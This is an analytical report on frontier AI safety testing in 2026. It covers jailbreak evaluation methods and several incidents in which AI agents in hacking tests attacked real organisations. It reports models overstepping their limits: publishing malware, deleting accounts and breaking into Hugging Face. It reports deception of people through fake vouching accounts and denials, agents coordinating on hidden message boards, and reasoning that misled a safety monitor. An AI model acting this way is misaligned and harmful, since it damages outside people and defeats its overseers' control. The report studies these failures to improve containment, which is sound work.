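If one attacker in 1,000 has read it, the rate is 1.1%, and the static test gave a good estimate. If one in ten has read it, the rate is 10.9%. The share of attackers who have read it may not stay low, because once a skilled attacker posts a working attack online, anyone can copy it.

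A static test is therefore a reasonable guide when attackers have little to gain, get few attempts and can do only limited damage if they succeed, as with a shop's chatbot that someone might trick into writing a rude poem. It is a poor guide for a safeguard against help with biological weapons, where a single success could be a disaster. Static tests are also good for checking whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. If a safeguard fails a static test, no adaptive test is needed to show that it can be broken.

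### How developers test safeguards in 2026

The leading developers now use adaptive tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI brought in human experts and outside testers, and used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests instead of just one. OpenAI also committed to running automated attacks continuously after release. For GPT-6 Astra, it combined fixed and adaptive tests by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then using its newest automated attackers to look for others.

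Automated attackers may have overtaken most people since Nasr and colleagues' contest. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a prompt injection test, compared with 13% for human participants, according to IT Brief UK. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded, so the two results aren't necessarily comparable.

Anthropic tests its agents against prompt injection with outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty that pays people for finding flaws. In coding tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

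AI4I (2026), an outside Italian research institute, tested jailbreaks instead and found higher attack success rates. It reports that both models stopped nearly all static attacks that disguised a harmful request, but its strongest adaptive attack worked on 11.5% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5. The adaptive attack involved no human expert and usually succeeded after one or two revisions.

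People can disagree about what counts as breaking a safeguard. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that the result wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Such disputes are easier to settle if the developer has already written down exactly what the safeguard should prevent, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues wanted a written threat model.

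Some developers give outside testers inside knowledge of their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that the institute could test others separately. The institute's team included specialists in biosecurity and red-teaming.

The institute has kept finding weaknesses in safeguards. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of GPT-5.6's pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's own report. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported and released the model,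 although the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

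## Irregular's hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

In 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into the computers of real companies. The tests came from Irregular, a security firm that AI developers hire to find out what a new model can do before releasing it. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed break-ins within a week of each other in July and August, and Google followed in September.

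### How the tests worked

Each test was a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The target belongs to a made-up company and sits in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most the model can do. Anthropic's models still had their safety training.

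According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but did not limit where the model could look for the hidden text. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it.

In one scenario described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that no real company or website uses an invented name, but the check missed that this one matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the fictional target's internal addresses, and the model kept to those addresses in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real site.

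### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has found seven runs, in four incidents, in which one of its Claude models got into somebody else's systems. The model worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target and could not quit | Got into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |
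| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the hidden text, then came across the real company with a similar name | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted a user's account | It lost access to the site |
| Internal research model | Its target switched off after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to get the fictional company to install malicious software | Published the software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security firm's database | The session timed out |

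In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects, but it now worries most about how Mythos 5 behaved. Mythos 5 set out to publish its software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the software within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages to check them. The damage could easily have been worse if other users had installed the software.

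### How Anthropic found them

Neither company caught any of these break-ins while it was happening. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By the time it published its findings on July 30, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

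The review missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January. Anthropic had wanted to publish quickly and used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August, about seven months after the incident, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

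Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, though four is a small sample.

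### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one two days later. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for the site. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May.

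Irregular writes that different models attacked the same real domain. During its runs, Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the company's site with names like "ctf", short for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI runs had left them there.

### One layer of protection

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The models also had safety training and staff could review transcripts, but these safeguards were not independent of the sandbox. When the sandbox was connected to the internet, the prompt's claim that there was no internet became false, and it gave the model a reason to treat any real company it encountered as part of the test.

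The same false claim can mislead a monitor. Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors, itself a language model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

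Someone could have checked for an internet connection before the first run by trying to load a public web page from inside the environment, which is ordinary security work. They would have had to try it from every machine the model might take over, because in two of the incidents the route to the internet went through other machines in the exercise. The two companies may have had different ideas of the intended set-up. Irregular considers internet access essential for some realistic tests, and it now plans to write down each test's set-up and agree it with the customer.

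Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Someone watching a 34-hour run live would have plenty of time to step in.

Impossible tasks also pushed the models to look outside the test environment. The internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down on schedule. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the quit command from working. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Engineers test a machine's emergency stop before anyone starts work, but nobody seems to have checked beforehand that these models could quit.

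Irregular also typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete at least thousands of runs on two or more models. If the runs took 34 hours and started immediately, a 48-hour deadline would leave 14 hours to read the transcripts. This may explain why nobody spotted the break-ins, but it is a poor excuse for not testing the internet connection, which takes minutes.

### Why a rare failure was likely to happen

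Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That sounds rare, but evaluators run these tests thousands of times. The formula for unsafe replies in a long conversation, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies here too, with *p* as the chance that a run reaches a real organisation and *n* as the number of runs. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, it gives:

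| Number of runs | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs have a 35% chance of producing at least one incident. The rate in Irregular's tests may have been higher, because the 141,006 runs may include tests built by others.

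To keep the chance of any incident below 1% over 10,000 runs, the chance per run, *p*, would have to be about one in a million. Evaluators cannot establish that with a trial. After 1,000 practice runs without an incident, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. So they can't rely on models usually staying inside the exercise, and have to cut the internet connection. The number of runs then matters much less, unless the model can break the isolation itself.

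Spot checks don't help much either. If one run in 10,000 has gone wrong and a reviewer reads 100 transcripts at random, the chance of picking the bad one is 1%.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but these were not. Four of Anthropic's seven runs involved the same scenario and the same real company, because every run of that scenario contained the same trap. Suppose a firm does 1,000 runs of each of 100 scenarios, and ten runs go wrong, all in one scenario. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the rate for that scenario is 1 in 100. Checking 100 company names against real domains would be much quicker than reading 100,000 transcripts.

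### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It was cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models had stopped when it realized its target was real.

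By September, Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, but it now also blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

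The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated about 1% of them as real.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.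 It is therefore hard to argue that Mythos 5 was simply deceived by its instructions.

The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. In replays from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but one run was a weak basis for the optimism in July.

The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a note from the operator forbidding access stopped the model in every replay. A clear instruction at the start might well have prevented the incident.

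Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. Language models graded many of the results, the answers changed with the wording of the questions, and a replay differs from the original run. But comparisons between conditions, such as replays with and without the operator's note, are more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic also found a possible cause in its own training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on tasks that were blocked for a legitimate reason, rewarding it for accepting the block. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers releasing that version a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

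Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem because they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since built one. In it, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the automated tester tries to provoke bad behavior. The newer models did harm only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake.

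A security engineer who finds an open connection can explain the break-ins and prevent more of them, so she has little reason to study the model's reasoning. Similarly, an alignment researcher could retrain the model without asking why the connection was open. Either a sealed sandbox or a model that stopped would have prevented the harm, so both the connection and the model's behavior were causes. In July, blaming the open connection was correct but incomplete, and it made the models' behavior look less worrying than it was.

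Some outside commentary still favours the operational explanation. Constantin, writing ten days after Anthropic revised its diagnosis, treats the incidents as a supplier-management problem and argues that a model acting aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what the exercise asked. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also locates the problem in the evaluation supply chain. This explains why four developers had the same trouble at the same time, but not why Mythos 5 continued after acknowledging that its target might be real.

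### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside organisations of its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. It has asked every organisation that tests these models to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows, and it resumed the tests with those practices in place.

| Practice | What happened in the incidents |
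|---|---|
| Block the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation | The connection was open and neither company had checked |
| Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access | The models did not need to escape, so this guards against a different failure |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Two models lost their targets |
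| State which targets and actions are allowed | The prompts set no limits |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds | One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months |

Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This small change helps because, if the sandbox fails, the claim becomes false and misleads the model, while the instruction still applies.

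However, instructions can lose their effect as a run continues. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. In these replays the model was already on its way to doing harm, so a limit set at the start might work better, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that one sentence will keep a model within its limits for 34 hours.

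Both lost targets were reachable when the run began, so checking in advance that the task could be solved would not have caught either problem. One target shut down a day later, and the model itself cut off the other. A working quit command would have helped in both cases, but it isn't on the list. A live monitor that reads the model's reasoning could be misled by it, as Anthropic's own monitor was, so it would make sense to add a second monitor that is given only actions and network traffic. Anthropic's new blocking monitors did reliably catch the behavior when it tested them on the incidents.

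### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular attributes the shared company name to human oversight. It adds that the real domain was not widely known, and that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes and that Irregular doesn't say which one applied. Irregular proposes to recheck names before each run, which is the right response if the domain appeared after the test was designed, but if it already existed, the first check needs to be better.

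Irregular also says that the whole issue came from a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The shared name explains only the Opus 4.7 runs.

Irregular argues that its logs are difficult to monitor because they are full of hacking that is part of the test, so ordinary tools flag nearly everything. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that a firm should have solved this before selling its services. It is hard to tell whether a model is behaving suspiciously when its task is to hack. But a simple program can detect any connection to an outside address, which is always a fault in a test that is meant to be sealed.

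Irregular's post says that the affected third parties were notified, so one of The Record's criticisms seems unfair. The Record reported that the post did not say whether the company had notified them.

Experts disagree about how foreseeable the problem was. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls blocking internet access one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, suggests in the same article that following every existing best practice may no longer be enough. Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, goes further, saying in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that neither scientists nor the industry have the answers yet.

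Mittelsteadt has the better case for these incidents. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, so the fix didn't require new science. Fredrikson's point applies more to models that can break out of a properly sealed sandbox.

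Irregular is a security firm, so its evaluators are unlikely to have lacked security training in general. They had thought carefully about what a malicious employee could do with a model's help, but they seem to have thought less about what the model itself could do to people outside the test. Irregular now describes models as a very different kind of insider risk and has promised a white paper on running such tests safely. According to Semafor, it has also cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

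Most of what is known about the models' behavior comes from Anthropic's investigation of itself, although Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as Anthropic's staff do (*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

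METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. In October it published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August risk report, without the wider access, so their review is not an independent check on what happened in Irregular's tests.

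## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with deliberate internet access

Unlike Irregular, whose hacking tests were online by accident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its own to the internet. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AI models taking one of these tests targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, traces this partly to a decision that AISI had made for earlier models and kept for too long.

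### What happened in the 122 runs

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. It ran seven models on a capture-the-flag task in these ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the models open internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

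| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, Mythos 5 denied it and used a second fake account to support its denial. The run lasted more than 34 hours, and Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of it.

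A maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran some of the model's other malicious code in an isolated environment, and the model briefly had access to that environment. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. Even so, one run in five is far higher than the incident rate in Irregular's tests, which was below 1 in 10,000. If each run had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, ten closely watched trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

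### A decision made for weaker models

AISI gave the agents open internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted its tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It knew this carried some risk and considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

System safety engineers try to prevent this through change management, which means reviewing a change's safety before making it. Since 1992, US law has required it in plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Before changing the equipment, chemicals or operating procedures, the plant has to consider the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original specification, so workers can swap a worn pump for an identical one without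 a review. A more powerful pump needs one even if it fits the same pipes, because the pipes may not withstand the pressure.

Evaluators should, by default, reconsider the risk decision when they swap one AI model for another, even if they only change a name in a settings file and rerun the same test. The test exists to find out how capable the new model is, so they can't assume beforehand that it is no more capable than the old one or treat the swap as a like-for-like replacement. They should also reconsider the decision when they switch off a safeguard or allow longer runs, since AISI has shown that agents can do more when they get more computing power.

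A safety decision can also become outdated even if nobody changes the test. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a safety decision and checking whether they still hold. AISI roughly assumed that agents would use the internet to fetch tools and would not direct actions at real people.

Several findings in 2026 gave reason to check that assumption. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The same month, the institute reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it. On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described an even clearer warning. During a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model had run code on an outside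 internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert.

Engineers in a chemical plant would call that a near miss and review every decision that depended on the same assumption. AISI responded by further securing its own systems. Its precautions in the July test also mainly protected the institute. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other infrastructure, and no agent tried to break out, but people elsewhere on the internet had no such protection.

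Change management also determines who may accept a risk. Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, more serious risks need approval from more senior officials, and a representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts the most serious ones. This keeps the decision away from engineers who mainly want the test to go ahead. The people exposed to AISI's tests were strangers, so someone would have had to represent them. AISI's blog post doesn't state who accepted the risk of internet access or what would have triggered a review.

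A one-page signed approval could have listed the models it covered, the safeguards that were off and the maximum length of a run, and it would have lapsed when any of these changed. AISI's admission is good evidence that nobody repeated the risk review in time. It is weaker evidence that AISI lacked expertise, because AISI had a security team, had published sandboxing guidelines and already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

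### What a clean record shows about the next model

AISI later tested how often different models would do something similar. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios with no connection to the real internet. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

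| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

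GPT-5.5 had a perfect record, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. A more capable model might overcome them, so months of good behavior from GPT-5.5 would have given an evaluator little reason to trust its successors with the same access.

AISI's July study of cheating found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The share of runs in which a model tried ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But if two models try equally often, the more capable one can do more damage.

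Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better in the simulations, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the later models had improved or had recognised the test.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for a trial, and an evaluator who approved internet access based on its answers could be badly misled. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then replayed the July incident from just before the model submitted its code. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued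 the task without being asked, it attacked in every replay. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they said this would cause harm.

### Prompts, limits and monitoring

In some runs, AISI gave the agents the wrong instructions, which made it look as if the task had no solution within its intended limits. A reader who summarized the technical report under Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* says the new range sometimes came with the old range's instructions. If that is right, a review of the new range could have caught the mistake by checking that each task was solvable as written. But the wrong instructions can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because agents also did so in some runs with the correct instructions.

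AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. It had not been clear to the institute that models with alignment training needed these instructions. Schneier, a security specialist, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

A clear prohibition would probably have helped a lot. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the heavily edited summary, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 replays (12%). The same words in the original prompt might have worked better or worse, but a failure rate near 12% would be far too high for a test that AISI ran 43 times with this model.

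AISI's security team discovered the incident on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detects signs such as unusual data transfers, so it might not have flagged an agent that sent its messages over an ordinary connection.

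A monitor built for this test could have checked for any attempt to open an account or contact a person, neither of which was part of the intended task. AISI had already used an AI monitor to find out-of-scope actions in its study of cheating, but it did not run a comparable monitor live during these tests.

### Why AISI called the margin narrow

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer who refused the code did not know that a government test was under way. Uber's operator in Tempe did know that her job was to watch for mistakes, but Uber still could not rely on her to pay attention.

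One refusal is also weak evidence of what would happen if an agent kept trying. If each maintainer independently had a 90% chance of rejecting a malicious contribution, an agent that approached ten projects would have a 65% chance of getting its code into at least one. Blocking the agent from posting to outside websites would protect all ten, however busy or trusting their maintainers were.

### Realism against containment

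AISI argues that tests should allow internet access because real attackers have it. If a model can hack into a company only after looking something up or downloading a tool, a test without internet access will make it seem less dangerous than it is, and the government may prepare too little. AISI also points out that open internet access and disabled filters were common in tests of the most advanced models.

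Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought the models best at hacking may need test environments completely cut off from the internet. Another objection is ethical, because the maintainers had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

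AISI gave its agents more internet access than realism required, because a test can be realistic without letting an agent write to strangers. Agents can get tools from local copies or a short list of approved sites, and evaluators can recruit someone to play a maintainer when testing whether a model can deceive one.

Simulations also have a drawback, however. In 89% of runs in AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results it was getting as fabricated, which makes it hard to know how the model would behave with real people. This matters less when evaluators are testing whether a model *can* break into a network, because the model must still get in to pass the test, even if its output describes the network as fake.

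OpenAI has moved towards sealed tests. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation, though the company's red-teaming agents found new ways to reach the internet from them.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring meant to block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and reassessed how it designs its tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now also check that a test's intended solution works. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

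AISI's hacking tests no longer include open internet access by default, and anyone who wants it has to justify it. This is close to what change management requires, provided the justification expires when a new model arrives. Otherwise, a justification written for Mythos 5 could still apply to a much stronger model, as the original decision did.

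## OpenAI's tests and the intrusion into Hugging Face

Unlike Irregular and AISI, OpenAI ran its hacking tests in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but its models got out. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took credentials, source code and some private data. OpenAI staff had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

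A program called Artifactory gave the agents a way out. AI agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory that downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. The agents couldn't go online themselves, but they could use Artifactory, which could. They all shared the same copy, so a file that one agent left there was visible to the rest.

### Who knew what, and when

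According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file it needed for its task. Others found the note and added their own, creating a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch web pages for them. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

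On June 27, a security alert went off. The responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents had given themselves administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but the responders seem to have discovered this only on July 5.

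They discovered it because the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory late on July 4. OpenAI handled this as an ordinary security incident. Staff took the program offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to the manufacturer and set up a fresh copy, which also cleared the message board. Tests resumed on July 7. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

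The agents were back online by July 8 and started a new message board the same day. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and the break-in began the next day. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion, but Hugging Face detected it and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system was responsible (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

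On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that the intruder was its own models.

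Before the break-in, three groups at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening. The team in May knew that agents were communicating with each other and getting online, the June responders knew which test was involved, and the July responders knew that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI closed the hole and rebuilt the server, which would be a sound response to an outside attacker. But it then launched tens of thousands of new agents with the same kind of task, and so the same reason to look for another hole.

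OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have.

A New York Times investigation suggests that other warnings did reach top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes its finding that two employees emailed them months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account of the later warnings.

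The employees were right about the gap in monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not use them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Very long runs and tasks that nobody had solved

In ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Like AISI, OpenAI (2026) had switched off the filters against hacking. It had also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its public products. Some agents could reason for far longer than any agent available to customers, and many ran for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

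Some tasks are impossible because not every flaw gives an attacker a way in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved.

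According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the main board began with an agent that concluded its flaw could never reveal the hidden text, because the program threw away the result. The agent left a message asking others for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

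Some invented numbers show why an impossible task is a hazard. Suppose an agent scores one point if the grader accepts its answer and nothing otherwise. Its chances of scoring are:

| What the agent does | Solvable task | Impossible task |
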